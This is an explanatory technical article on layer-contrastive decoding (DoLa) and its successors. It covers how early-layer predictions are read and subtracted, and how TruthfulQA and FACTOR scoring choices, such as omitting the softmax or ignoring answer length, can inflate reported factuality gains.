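# Choosing the Early Layer in Layer-Contrastive Decoding, and the Methods That Followed DoLa

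## What layer-contrastive decoding does

Layer-contrastive decoding is a way of generating text from a language model that aims to reduce hallucinations (fluent but false statements) without retraining the model or giving it documents to consult. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities normally come from the model's last layer. Layer-contrastive decoding also computes them from an earlier layer, and favours tokens whose probability rose from the earlier layer to the last.

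The best-known version is DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers). In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) tested it on four LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters and measured a slowdown of only 1 to 8 per cent. It is much harder to determine whether DoLa makes a model more factual, and which part of the method is responsible for any improvement.

### Reading a prediction from an early layer

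A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, begins by turning each input token into a vector, a list of numbers. In the largest GPT-2 model that list has 1,600 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (48 in that model), and each layer adds a correction to it. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the step as

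h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

where h_ℓ, the hidden state, is the vector that enters layer ℓ, and F_ℓ is whatever that layer computes. After the last layer an output head rescales the vector and multiplies it by a matrix W, which yields one raw score, or logit, for each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, leaving positive numbers that add up to one. That is the next-token distribution. A decoding rule then picks from it: greedy search takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities.

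Early exit means applying the output head sooner. Every hidden state has the same length as the last one, so the multiplication goes through at any layer. The logits that a model normally uses equal

Norm[h_ℓ + all later corrections] · W

and the early-exit logits at layer ℓ are simply

Norm[h_ℓ] · W

An early exit therefore shows what the model would have predicted if every remaining layer had added nothing.

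The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the practice of applying the output head to intermediate layers in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*, and called it the "logit lens". On GPT-2 it mostly gave readable results. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense, later ones gave words of roughly the right kind, and still later ones gave better candidates. After the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", some layers predicted "oreceptor" before the model arrived at the correct "oregressive". Nostalgebraist points out that a network could instead rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same final answer, in which case the output head would return gibberish from every layer but the last. Two features of transformers make this less likely. Layers add corrections to a running total, so the coordinates tend to stay the same, and training usually penalises large weights, which spreads a computation over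 many small steps.

Early-exit predictions are less reliable in some other models. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top early-exit token was often the input token itself in more than half the layers. They also found a systematic bias towards some vocabulary items. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average early-exit distribution differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model. Their remedy, the tuned lens, trains a small correction for each layer, but DoLa reads the early layers without one. *PruneCD* (2025) describes a different defect, early-exit distributions so flat that nearly every token gets a probability of about one in a hundred thousand. Any error in the early-exit distribution directly affects the comparison with the final layer.

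### Subtracting a weaker prediction

The comparison itself is older than DoLa and began with two separate models. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, started from the observation that the typical failures of large language models, such as repeating a phrase or drifting off topic, are more common still in small ones. So they ran a large "expert" (OPT with 13 billion parameters) beside a small "amateur" (OPT with 125 million) and scored each candidate token x by

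log p_expert(x) − log p_amateur(x)

A token scores well when the expert gives it far more probability than the amateur does. In one example, the expert gave high probability to "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", which the passage had already mentioned, and only 0.1 to the correct continuation, "1961". The contrast still strongly favoured "1961".

Used alone, this score produces two kinds of error. A false positive occurs when an absurd token wins because the ratio of its two tiny probabilities is huge. In the same passage, "NetMessage" had the highest contrast, 10.6, with a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the expert and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the amateur. A false negative occurs when both models give the right token a high probability. After the fragment "unic", both give "orn" a probability close to 0.99, so its contrast is about 0.0006 and bad continuations outrank it.

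Li and colleagues prevent both errors with a plausibility constraint. A token may compete only if

p_expert(x) ≥ α · (the highest probability the expert gives any token)

and they set α to 0.1. "NetMessage" falls short of the threshold by many orders of magnitude. "orn" becomes the only token left in the running, so its poor score does no harm. A little arithmetic gives the general cut-off: once the top token holds more than about 91 per cent of the probability, everything else together holds less than a tenth of that, nothing else qualifies, and the contrast has no effect.

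The constraint can also improve results by itself when tokens are sampled at random, because it removes unlikely tokens that the baseline would sometimes pick. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025), a study of models that answer questions about images, found that sampling with the constraint and no contrast did about as well as various contrastive methods. Under greedy search, the constraint alone changes nothing, because the top token always passes. Chuang and colleagues used greedy search for their short-answer and reasoning tasks, so the constraint alone can't explain those results, but it could have helped in their chatbot test, where they sampled.

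### Two layers in place of two models

In *The Benefits of Bad Advice*, Gera, Friedman and colleagues (2023) took the expert and the amateur from the same network. Their method, autocontrastive decoding, uses the last layer of a small model as the expert and a middle layer as the amateur. In GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters), for example, these are layers 24 and 12. They froze the model and trained new output heads for the layers they wanted to read predictions from.

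With greedy search on Wikipedia prompts, the method raised a measure of lexical diversity from 0.21 to 0.75 and slightly improved coherence with the prompt. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from its wider context, rose from 0.43 to 0.55, above the 0.51 of a GPT-2 model four times the size. On ordinary Wikipedia text, the method did not improve the model's predictions overall. None of these tests measured factual accuracy, and Gera and colleagues report anecdotally that the method can increase hallucination.

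That makes DoLa a slightly surprising sequel, since it uses nearly the same subtraction to get the opposite effect. Chuang and colleagues dropped the trained heads in favour of plain early exit, moved to models with 32 to 80 layers, and let the early layer change from token to token according to how far its distribution lies from the final one. They attribute the disagreement over hallucination to model size. Their score is

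log q_N(x) − log q_M(x)

Here q_N is the distribution from the final layer, N, and q_M is the early-exit distribution from an earlier layer, M. DoLa calls M the premature layer and N the mature layer. The plausibility constraint carries over unchanged: a token is kept only if q_N(x) is at least 0.1 times the top token's q_N. All other tokens get a score of minus infinity, and a final softmax turns the scores back into probabilities.

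Chuang and colleagues argue that this should favour facts because the lower layers of a large model carry mainly linguistic knowledge, roughly what sort of word would fit, and the higher layers add factual knowledge. Their example is the capital of Washington State. The wrong answer, "Seattle", has a high probability at every layer, presumably because it is syntactically plausible. The right answer, "Olympia", becomes more probable from the lower layers to the higher ones. Subtracting an early layer cancels much of the support for "Seattle" and leaves "Olympia" ahead.

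Suppose the final layer assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.50 and "Olympia" 0.30, while the early layer assigns them 0.50 and 0.03. Greedy search on the final layer would pick "Seattle". The contrast scores are log(0.50/0.50) = 0 for "Seattle" and log(0.30/0.03) ≈ 2.3 for "Olympia". If those two are the only candidates, a softmax over these scores gives "Olympia" a probability of 91 per cent.

But suppose "Tacoma" also had 0.06 at the final layer and 0.001 at the early one. It clears the threshold, which stands at 0.05, and its ratio is 60 against Olympia's 10, so "Tacoma" wins. Once a token has passed the constraint, only the growth in its probability counts. How probable it was to begin with drops out. Not every contrastive method works this way: the general formula that Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, give in their survey of decoding methods keeps the original logits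 and adds a multiple of the difference. (They use the letter α for that multiple, which has nothing to do with the α of the plausibility constraint.)

The formula does not measure truth, so a popular myth that gains probability in the upper layers gets the same boost as a fact. The case for DoLa therefore depends on an empirical claim about where in the network correct answers gain probability relative to wrong ones. That claim is disputed. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that 24 configurations of layer contrast brought no meaningful net gain in correct answers.

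The formula shows why the choice of early layer matters so much. If the early distribution is uniform, the subtraction takes the same amount from every token and leaves the final layer's ranking unchanged. This is the problem with the flat early exits in *PruneCD*. If the early distribution is identical to the final one, every surviving token scores zero and the contrast cannot rank them. A useful early layer has to lie between these cases, giving tempting wrong answers enough probability for the subtraction to lower their scores, but not yet giving much to the right answer.

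### What the benchmarks ask

Chuang and colleagues judged DoLa mainly on four benchmarks. One of them, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), has 817 questions in 38 categories that some people answer falsely because of a misconception. One question is when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed. The 33-billion-parameter LLaMA gave July 4, 1776 with ordinary decoding and the correct date, August 2, with DoLa. Researchers use the benchmark either as multiple choice, scored with MC1, MC2 and MC3, or with free answers that a judge rates for truth and informativeness. The judge rates informativeness because an answer like "I have no comment" is truthful but uninformative.

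TruthfulQA is an odd test for this method. Lin and colleagues designed it to detect falsehoods that models learn by imitating human text, and Chuang and colleagues concede that DoLa cannot correct misinformation learned in training. DoLa can help only where the model has learned the correct answer as well as the false one.

FACTOR tests facts in longer passages. Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues presented it in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (2023). They built it by automatically turning a factual corpus into test items that set a true statement against similar false ones. FACTOR has three sets, Wiki, News and Expert. Chuang and colleagues used Wiki and News, where each item has a long paragraph and four possible completions, one of them correct.

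StrategyQA and GSM8K test reasoning, and the model writes out its steps before it answers. StrategyQA asks questions that require combining several facts, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. GSM8K consists of math word problems, so a model can get all the facts right and still make an arithmetic mistake.

### What the user has to decide

Gera and colleagues fixed one middle layer for all their experiments and remarked that choosing the best one "may not be trivial". Anyone who wants to use or judge a method of this kind has at least four choices to make:

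- How to score the result: with which metric, and with or without the final softmax when the task is multiple choice.
- Which range of layers to consider as candidates.
- Which layer within that range to subtract, and whether to fix it for the whole task or pick it afresh for each token.
- Whether to rely on one early layer at all, or to combine many of them or put something else in its place.

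## How answers are scored and why this changes the measured gain

In the DoLa paper, Chuang and colleagues report that LLaMA-7B, the smallest of their four LLaMA models, gained a little under 4 percentage points on FACTOR and 23 points on one of the TruthfulQA measures. In both tests, the model scores ready-made answers instead of writing its own. Differences in the questions may explain some of the gap between these gains, but a good part of it comes from how each test turns token scores into a final score.

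### MC1, MC2 and MC3

In this form of TruthfulQA the model does not pick from a list. The evaluator puts the question after six worked examples, appends one candidate answer, and adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the answer's tokens. Repeating this for every candidate gives each one a score, s. Three measures summarise the scores:

- **MC1** uses a list with exactly one true answer. It is the percentage of questions on which that answer scores highest.
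- **MC2** uses a list that can contain several true answers. It is the sum of e^s over the true answers, divided by the sum of e^s over all the answers, averaged over questions.
- **MC3** uses the same list as MC2. As usually computed, it is the share of true answers that score higher than every false one, again averaged over questions.

Suppose a question's true answers score −4 and −6, and its false answers score −5 and −7. MC2 is 73 per cent. MC3 is 50 per cent, because only one of the two true answers beats the best false one. If the MC1 list contains the true answer at −4 and both false ones, the model gets the question right on MC1.

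Some papers describe these measures differently. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, define MC3 as whether the set of correct answers gets a higher likelihood than the wrong ones, which could be read as an all-or-nothing score. Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, call MC2 "normalized" and MC3 "unnormalized", which suggests that MC3 is MC2 without the division. Without the division, the score would be about 2 per cent in the example above, and lower for longer answers. Sakai and colleagues report MC3 values between 20 and 27 per cent for plain models, so they probably computed the usual ranking measure despite calling it "unnormalized".

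MC2 depends on how far apart the scores lie as well as on their order. If the gaps in the example were ten times as wide, MC1 and MC3 would stay the same, but MC2 would rise from 73 to over 99.9 per cent. If a false answer had the highest score, the wider gaps would instead reduce MC2 to nearly zero. Chuang and colleagues consider MC2 and MC3 more stable than the "winner takes all" MC1, but this is doubtful for MC2. When Da Silva and colleagues tightened the plausibility constraint on Mistral 7B from α = 0 to α = 0.9, MC1 fell from 31.6 to 27.3 and MC3 from 23.9 to 20.3, while MC2 rose from 48.2 to 53.3.

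### Adding up raw contrast scores

For multiple-choice TruthfulQA, and for no other test, Chuang and colleagues left out DoLa's final softmax and summed the raw contrast scores over each answer's tokens. They explain in an appendix that this gave better results, and that they saw no such effect on other datasets. Their comparison covers LLaMA-7B:

| LLaMA-7B | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 25.6 | 40.6 | 19.2 |
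| DoLa with the final softmax | 31.9 | 52.2 | 28.2 |
| DoLa without the final softmax | 32.2 | 63.8 | 32.1 |

When the softmax is restored, nearly all of the MC1 gain and about 70 per cent of the MC3 gain remain. But half of the MC2 gain, 11.6 of 23.2 points, comes from leaving the softmax out.

The published results for the three larger LLaMA models were all computed without the softmax. MC1 changes by only +0.6, −1.2 and +0.3 points on the 13B, 33B and 65B models, while MC2 rises by 21.6, 12.8 and 17.7 points. Chuang and colleagues attribute the MC1 drop on the 33B model to that metric's sensitivity to fluctuations. The missing softmax could equally explain why MC2 rose so much while MC1 did not. It may also have influenced which layers they used, since they picked the layer range with the best MC3.

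Da Silva and colleagues object that raw contrast scores are not log-probabilities, so adding them up rewards or punishes length. A log-probability is never above zero, so each extra token lowers an answer's total or leaves it unchanged, and ordinary scoring favours short answers, as EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* explains. But a contrast score is positive whenever the final layer gives a token more probability than the early layer did. If most tokens in an answer have positive scores, an extra token usually raises the total, and the scoring favours longer answers.

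Da Silva and colleagues write that the raw scores are all positive. That can't be true for the whole vocabulary, because both distributions add up to one and some tokens must lose probability if others gain it. But it is plausible for the tokens of a sensible answer, which are the ones that enter the sum.

Adding the same offset to every token's score can change which answer wins when the answers differ in length. Suppose one answer has 3 tokens, another has 6, and every token scores −1. The totals are −3 and −6, so the shorter answer wins. If we add 2 to every token's score, the totals become +3 and +6 and the longer answer wins, even though the model's ranking of tokens has not changed.

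The offset would have no effect with a softmax, because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. Dividing each total by the number of tokens, one of the alternatives EleutherAI describes, would also neutralise it, because both answers would average −1 before the change and +1 after it.

### A control with no early layer

Da Silva and colleagues tested this without using an early layer. They subtracted the smallest final-layer logit from all the others and itself, so that none was negative, and added a constant. They then summed the results over each answer without a softmax. Larger constants raised all three measures and negative ones lowered them, with a constant of 20 giving the biggest improvement.

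| MC1 / MC2 / MC3 | LLaMA-7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 25.7 / 40.6 / 19.2 | 25.1 / 39.6 / 18.8 |
| DoLa with the final softmax | 31.8 / 52.0 / 28.0 | 25.1 / 39.5 / 18.7 |
| DoLa without the final softmax | 31.6 / 61.8 / 30.1 | 31.2 / 61.2 / 30.3 |
| Final layer plus 20, no softmax | 31.8 / 61.5 / 30.0 | 34.4 / 51.9 / 25.9 |

On LLaMA-7B, the control scores almost the same as softmax-free DoLa. On MC1, it scores higher than softmax-free DoLa on all ten models that Da Silva and colleagues tested. Yet it cannot have made any model more truthful, because it does not change any next-token prediction. It exploits the fact that the right answer in TruthfulQA is sometimes the longest one. On Qwen 2 72B, however, it lowered MC1 from 44.2 to 40.4 while raising MC2 from 62.6 to 68.0.

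The most worrying results are in the column for OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Under DoLa's original scoring, which omits the softmax, DoLa appears to raise OLMo's MC2 by more than 21 points, but the gain disappears when the softmax is included.

Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that LLaMA-7B still gains substantially with the softmax, so their claim that raw scores give "the illusion" of an improvement is too strong for that model. On most of their other models, little or no gain remains. Even the LLaMA-7B gain may depend partly on answer length, since proper log-probabilities have their own bias towards short answers. Scoring each answer by its average log-probability per token would be an easy way to check.

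### The plausibility constraint in multiple choice

The appendix to *Steering off Course* appears to contain a contradiction. Its headline MC1 for LLaMA-7B with DoLa is 0.32, but the search over four layer ranges gives at most 0.2546, slightly below the plain model's 0.2570.

The two figures come from different values of α. Da Silva and colleagues first compared layer ranges with α fixed at 0.1, the value in the DoLa paper. They then kept the best range, the upper half of the layers, and tried six values of α. The 0.32 is the result at α = 0, which removes the plausibility constraint. With the constraint at its standard setting and the softmax in place, DoLa does not improve LLaMA-7B's MC1 score and barely improves its MC3 score.

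The TruthfulQA multiple-choice scores published by Chuang and colleagues probably also come from a run in which the constraint was inactive, although they state that they set α to 0.1. Their scores with the softmax (31.9, 52.2 and 28.2) are very close to what Da Silva and colleagues get at α = 0 (31.8, 52.0 and 28.0) and far from what they get at 0.1 (25.5, 44.1 and 19.3).

If so, the multiple-choice test measures a different method from the one used to generate text. A model generating text needs the constraint to keep out absurd tokens, but multiple-choice answers are already written.

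The constraint causes a different problem when scoring ready-made answers, which often include tokens that the model finds too improbable to pass the threshold. Chuang and colleagues replaced the usual score of minus infinity for such tokens with −1000. Ordinary contrast scores are far smaller in size (the extreme "NetMessage" case had a contrast of 10.6), so the answer with the fewest failing tokens scores highest. The final layer alone determines how many tokens fail, and the contrast matters only when answers tie on that number.

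The opposite happens on FACTOR. On its news articles, Da Silva and colleagues measured 58.5 per cent for plain LLaMA-7B, 58.8 for DoLa with no constraint and 62.5 with α at 0.1. Almost all of the gain appears only when the constraint is on, so part of it could come from the penalty on tokens that fail the constraint. A control that applied the penalty without any contrast would show how much. The contrast must still contribute, because accuracy at α = 0.1 ranged from 53.7 to 62.5 depending on which layers they used.

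The FACTOR result, at least, does not come from a missing softmax. Da Silva and colleagues label the original FACTOR figures as softmax-free, but Chuang and colleagues say they dropped the softmax only for TruthfulQA. The figures are close in any case, at 62.0 in the DoLa paper and 62.5 in the replication.

### Reading the scores of later methods

Later papers usually compare their methods with DoLa on these same measures, so the scoring problem applies to them too. Sakai and colleagues keep DoLa's subtraction but choose the early layer using attention, the weights a model gives to earlier tokens. They follow DoLa's evaluation protocol but don't specify whether that includes leaving out the softmax. This is also unclear from their results, because the scores they report for DoLa on LLaMA-7B (34.6, 56.5 and 30.5) match neither of the original rows, although their plain-model scores are close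 to the original ones.

Their best variant on LLaMA-7B picks the layer whose attention is most concentrated. Compared with DoLa, it loses 1.2 points on MC1 and gains 6.3 on MC2 and 6.0 on MC3. A length effect could produce this pattern. If the scoring has no softmax, then switching to another early layer changes the typical size of a token's contrast score, and with it the advantage of long answers. Using the same scoring for every method in a table does not remove that problem. (It also affects the original comparison between fixed and per-token layers on TruthfulQA.)

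Sakai and colleagues offer another explanation, based on LLaMA-33B. DoLa's scores for the true answers to a question have a standard deviation of 31.3, against 17.5 for their flattest variant, and they argue that flatter scores suit measures with several true answers. But true answers also differ in length, which spreads out their summed scores. FACTOR offers a rough check because its false completions are close variants of the true one, so length should matter less. On FACTOR with LLaMA-7B, the concentrated-attention variant no longer has a clear advantage, scoring 62.0 on both the Wiki and News sets against DoLa's 62.1 and 61.7.

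The same caution applies to other successors. Zhang and colleagues (2024) claim that SLED, which adjusts the final logits with evidence from all the early layers, improves factual accuracy by up to 20 per cent over existing decoding methods on a mix of multiple-choice, open-ended and reasoning tasks. A multiple-choice gain in SLED, PruneCD or END (which reweights tokens by their entropy across layers) is convincing only if the scores are proper log-probabilities or the gain persists after correcting for length. A rise in MC2 without a rise in MC1 is especially suspect.

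*New improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, a 2025 post by TruthfulQA's creators, describes a separate flaw in the benchmark's multiple-choice versions that could inflate scores, and recommends a corrected version. Models performed very similarly on the old and new versions, so the creators consider past results likely valid. However, they compared only models, so their check doesn't establish whether results are valid for a decoding method that changes how the answers are scored.

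### Letting the model write the answer

Open-ended generation avoids the length problem because the model writes only one answer, so there are no total scores to compare across answers of different lengths. Under greedy search, the final softmax also makes no difference, since it never changes which token ranks first.

On open-ended TruthfulQA, Chuang and colleagues report that DoLa raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative by 12 to 17 points across the four LLaMA models. This result is better evidence than the MC2 scores, but it relies on automatic judges. Chuang's instructions in *Code for the paper "DoLa"* call for two fine-tuned GPT-3 models, one to rate truth and the other informativeness.

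The results for LLaMA-33B show how the combined score can mislead. DoLa raised it from 31.7 to 49.1 per cent, yet the share of truthful answers fell from 62.5 to 56.4 per cent. The plain model replied "I have no comment" to 38.1 per cent of the questions, which counts as truthful, and DoLa cut that to 8.2 per cent. As a rough correction, we can exclude these replies, treating them all as truthful. The truthful share of the remaining answers then rises from about 39 per cent to 53 per cent with DoLa, and the other three models show similar gains of 13 to 14 points. The comparison is imperfect because the model does not decline the same questions with and without DoLa, but it suggests that DoLa did more than discourage refusals.

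The judges also made errors, as the published percentages show. They rated 69.0 per cent of the plain 33B model's answers informative and the other 31.0 per cent uninformative, but 38.1 per cent of the answers were "I have no comment". At least 7 per cent of all answers must therefore have been refusals wrongly rated informative.

The comparison with two-model contrastive decoding is also inconsistent. The combined scores for that method equal its average truth rating multiplied by its average informativeness rating (for the 33B model, 81.5 per cent times 45.0 per cent gives the reported 36.7), but the scores for DoLa and the plain models do not follow that formula. Multiplying averages overstates the combined score of a method that often refuses, because its truthful answers and its informative answers are mostly not the same ones. DoLa's lead over contrastive decoding is therefore probably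 larger than reported.

Chuang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge longer chatbot answers to 80 questions, and it generally preferred DoLa's. This is weak evidence that DoLa's answers were more factual, because DoLa still raised the 33B model's average score from 6.89 to 7.84 out of 10 when they told GPT-4 to ignore factual accuracy and rate only grammar and cohesion. They also show cases where DoLa's answer was more detailed but less relevant to the question.

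OpenAI no longer offers the GPT-3 evaluation, as Da Silva and colleagues note, so nobody can rerun the original TruthfulQA judging as described. They tested only multiple choice, as did Sakai and colleagues, who name free-form generation as the next step. A later paper that tests open-ended answers has to use a different judge, so its percentages are directly comparable with DoLa's only if it also reruns DoLa under that judge.

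## Choosing the range of candidate layers

At every token, DoLa selects the earlier layer whose prediction differs most from the final layer's. Chuang and colleagues divide the layers into two to four consecutive ranges, try each range on validation data, and then search only the best one. They also skip the odd-numbered layers to save time. Together, these restrictions leave eight candidates per token in the 32-layer LLaMA-7B.

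### Why the search doesn't cover every layer

Part of the reason is that ranges take fewer runs to tune. Choosing a single fixed early layer would require testing every candidate on validation data, which Chuang and colleagues put at 16 to 40 runs, whereas testing the ranges takes two to four.

Without a limit, the search would also select layer 0 most of the time. Layer 0 is the word embedding, the vector for the latest token before any transformer layer processes it. Chuang and colleagues ran LLaMA-7B on about 3,250 examples from CoNLL-2003, a dataset with labelled names, and recorded which even-numbered layer differed most from the final one at each token. It was layer 0 for 76 per cent of ordinary tokens. For tokens in names, it was layer 0 in 36 per cent of cases and a layer in the upper half in 59 per cent.

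Limiting the search seems to help slightly on multiple-choice TruthfulQA. The four LLaMA models scored between 30.7 and 31.7 on MC3 with every even-numbered layer available, and between 32.1 and 34.8 with the chosen range, a gain of 0.9 to 3.8 points. MC1 moved by between −1.6 and +1.4 points, with no clear direction. All of these scores come from the version without the final softmax, so answer length may have affected them.

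### The ranges that validation picked

For TruthfulQA, Chuang and colleagues split the questions in two, chose the range with the best MC3 on one half, tested it on the other, and then swapped the halves. For FACTOR, they used the News and Wiki sets as the two halves. On both benchmarks, the two halves always led to the same range. For GSM8K, they validated on a random tenth of the training questions. The table lists the first and last candidate in each chosen range, counting only even-numbered layers.

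| Model | Layers | Ranges tried | TruthfulQA | FACTOR and GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 32 | 2 | 16–30 | 0–14 |
| LLaMA-13B | 40 | 2 | 20–38 | 0–18 |
| LLaMA-33B | 60 | 3 | 40–58 | 0–18 |
| LLaMA-65B | 80 | 4 | 60–78 | 0–18 |
| MPT-7B | 32 | 4 | 24–30 | 2–6 |

All five models use the top range for TruthfulQA and the bottom range for FACTOR and GSM8K. (MPT-7B, from the company MosaicML, is the only one outside the LLaMA family.)

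The other tasks in the DoLa paper add no independent evidence for this pattern. The paper reuses the range that performed best on GSM8K for StrategyQA and the chatbot questions, and the multiple-choice TruthfulQA range for open-ended TruthfulQA. DoLa needs no training, but choosing the range requires labelled examples from the task or a similar one.

### Short answers and long sentences

Chuang and colleagues attribute the pattern to answer length. TruthfulQA answers are short, and a few tokens determine whether they are true. LLaMA's predictions for such tokens seem to keep changing until the last few layers, so a layer in the top range may still give the tempting wrong answer a higher probability. FACTOR completions are whole sentences made up mostly of ordinary words, and the predictions for those words usually stop changing by the middle layers. A high layer's distribution for them is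 therefore almost the same as the final one and gives little contrast, while a low layer gives more. For reasoning tasks, they add that subtracting a low layer shouldn't damage the model's reasoning, because low layers lack reasoning ability.

The CoNLL-2003 results fit the first part of this explanation, since predictions for names change in later layers than predictions for other words. But Chuang and colleagues gave the model existing text, and they concede that it may have predicted a name where the text had an ordinary word, or the reverse. The experiment also measures only where predictions change, not which range produces better answers.

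The search for the best fixed layer comes closer to a direct test. Validation picked a layer between 2 and 10 for every LLaMA model on FACTOR, and between 6 and 14 on the reasoning tasks. The preference for low layers on longer text therefore seems reliable within this family. The choices on TruthfulQA were less consistent. Both halves of the questions led to layer 30 for LLaMA-7B and layer 38 for LLaMA-13B, which are near the top. For the 33B model, one half led to layer 50 and the other to layer 38, and for the 65B model, the two layers were 36 and 72. Layer 38 of 60 and layer 36 of 80 are both outside the top range.

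The result of using layer 0 alone on TruthfulQA is harder to reconcile with the explanation. On LLaMA-7B, this raised MC3 from 19.2 to 30.1, compared with 32.1 for the top range. Across the four models, layer 0 alone gave 67 to 84 per cent of the top range's MC3 gain. Yet the vector at layer 0 depends only on the latest token, so its early-exit distribution can't reflect the question, let alone favour a tempting wrong answer to it. The missing softmax is a more likely source of most of that gain, for the reasons given in the previous section.

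TruthfulQA and FACTOR differ in answer length, but also in subject matter and in whether the scores pass through a final softmax, which complicates the comparison between them. A cleaner test would ask for the same facts in short and long form and score both the same way, but Chuang and colleagues report no such test. The preference for high layers on TruthfulQA may still be real. Da Silva and colleagues restored the softmax and also found that the upper half of LLaMA-7B was the best range, though it brought no gain on MC1 at the usual α.

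### Whether the pattern holds on newer models

In their 2026 study of attention-based selection, Sakai and colleagues also ran DoLa's own rule on ten models and chose a range for each by validation. The four original LLaMA models received the same ranges as before. The other six mostly broke the pattern:

| Model | Layers | TruthfulQA | FACTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32 | bottom (0–14) | bottom (0–14) |
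| Gemma-7B | 28 | top (14–26) | top (14–26) |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 32 | bottom (0–14) | top (16–30) |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 28 | bottom (2–12) | bottom (2–12) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | bottom (2–12) | bottom (2–12) |
| Phi-2 | 32 | top (16–30) | bottom (0–14) |

Only Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, follows the original pattern. LLaMA-3.1-8B reverses it, and the other four use the same range for both tasks. If top or bottom were picked at random each time, with equal odds, we would expect 1.5 of the six models to follow the pattern, 1.5 to reverse it, and three to use the same range for both tasks. The actual counts are one, one and four. Six models are too few to rule out a weak tendency, but nothing here suggests that the rule carries over to other models. Depth doesn't explain the difference, because Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B have 32 layers, like LLaMA-7B.

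The reversal on LLaMA-3.1-8B probably shouldn't be given much weight, because the two halves of the network score almost the same on TruthfulQA. DoLa's rule, searching the bottom half, scored 35.6, 57.4 and 30.6 on MC1, MC2 and MC3, while one of the attention-based rules, searching the top half, scored 35.6, 57.5 and 30.6. On Mistral-7B, the same two rules again searched opposite halves, and no score differed by more than 0.2 points. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the range, since the rules differ too, but validation seems to have been choosing between nearly equal options. The gap is slightly larger on FACTOR's News set, where, for LLaMA-3.1-8B, DoLa's rule scored 75.9 in the top half and the attention-based rules scored 74.6 to 74.8 in the bottom half. The Wiki scores were nearly equal.

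The choice of half makes little difference, which is odd for a method that is supposed to work by subtracting a particular layer. One possible explanation is a defect that *PruneCD* describes. The early-exit distributions of these models may be nearly flat in both halves, so subtracting them changes little. The 8-point rise in MC2 over plain decoding on both models would then have to come from the scoring or the plausibility constraint.

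Another weakness of validating on a few ranges is that it can select the best one even when all of them lower accuracy. On Gemma-2-2B, for example, DoLa lowered accuracy from 52.4 to 40.4 per cent on FACTOR's Wiki set and from 67.7 to 46.5 on News, so the options tested should include plain decoding. The best range can also depend on the rule that picks the layer, so a change of rule requires new validation. With LLaMA-33B on TruthfulQA, two of the three attention-based rules did best with the middle range, while DoLa's rule did best with the top one. Sakai and colleagues list the need for this validation as a limitation of their own methods and call for a way to automate it.

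### Why some models can't use layer 0

Several of the bottom ranges above start at layer 2. A language model uses one vector per vocabulary item to turn input tokens into hidden states, and another in the output matrix W. Some models save memory by using the same vectors for both, which is called tying the embeddings.

In such a model, an early exit at layer 0 compares the current token's vector with a table that contains that very vector. If the current token is i and its vector is e_i, then, leaving aside any rescaling, the logit of each token j is

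e_i · e_j

The dot product of the current token's vector e_i with itself is its squared length, which is usually larger than its dot product with any other token's vector. So layer 0 tends to predict the current token again, such as another "is" after "The capital of Washington State is". Chuang and colleagues describe the operation as close to an identity mapping.

Subtracting that prediction would lower the score of a second "is", which was already unlikely, and do little to separate "Seattle" from "Olympia". Worse, a distribution concentrated on the wrong token is about as far from the final layer's as possible, so DoLa's rule would keep selecting layer 0. Chuang and colleagues therefore exclude layer 0 for MPT-7B, and Sakai and colleagues do the same for the Gemma models and LLaMA-3.2-3B. The original LLaMA models have separate input and output vectors, so layer 0 remains a candidate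 for them.

### The dola_layers option

Most people who try DoLa will probably use the code in Hugging Face's Transformers library. Its dola_layers option accepts "low", "high" or an explicit list of layers. For models with up to 40 layers, "low" and "high" mean the lower and upper half. For deeper models, they mean the first 20 and the last 20 layers. Both settings use every second layer in their range, and "low" starts at layer 2 if the embeddings are tied.

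These settings exactly match the validated ranges for the four original LLaMA models but not for MPT-7B, where "low" covers layers 2 to 14 instead of 2 to 6. Using candidate layers from the middle of a deep model requires an explicit list. A list with one entry fixes the early layer for the whole text.

The current code has no default range and stops with an error if the user doesn't set dola_layers. Hugging Face's *Generate*, the code change that first added DoLa to the library, repeats the DoLa paper's advice to use "high" for short answers and "low" for longer reasoning. Given the results on newer models, this advice is at best a starting point for validation.

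The same documentation shows LLaMA-7B answering a question about when the Declaration of Independence was signed. With "high", the answer opens with July 4 and gives August 2 as the signing date only in its second sentence. With layers 28 and 30 alone, it gives August 2 immediately. However, the second run also used a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, so the range may not explain the difference. Chuang and colleagues set this penalty to 1.2 because DoLa sometimes repeats earlier sentences. The penalty improved DoLa on StrategyQA and GSM8K but hurt plain decoding. The Hugging Face code warns users who set a lower value but does not change it.

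For LLaMA-style models, the Hugging Face code applies the output matrix to the early layers without the rescaling that normally comes first, which could affect the flat distributions discussed above. If an early hidden state has small values, its logits are close together and its distribution is nearly flat.

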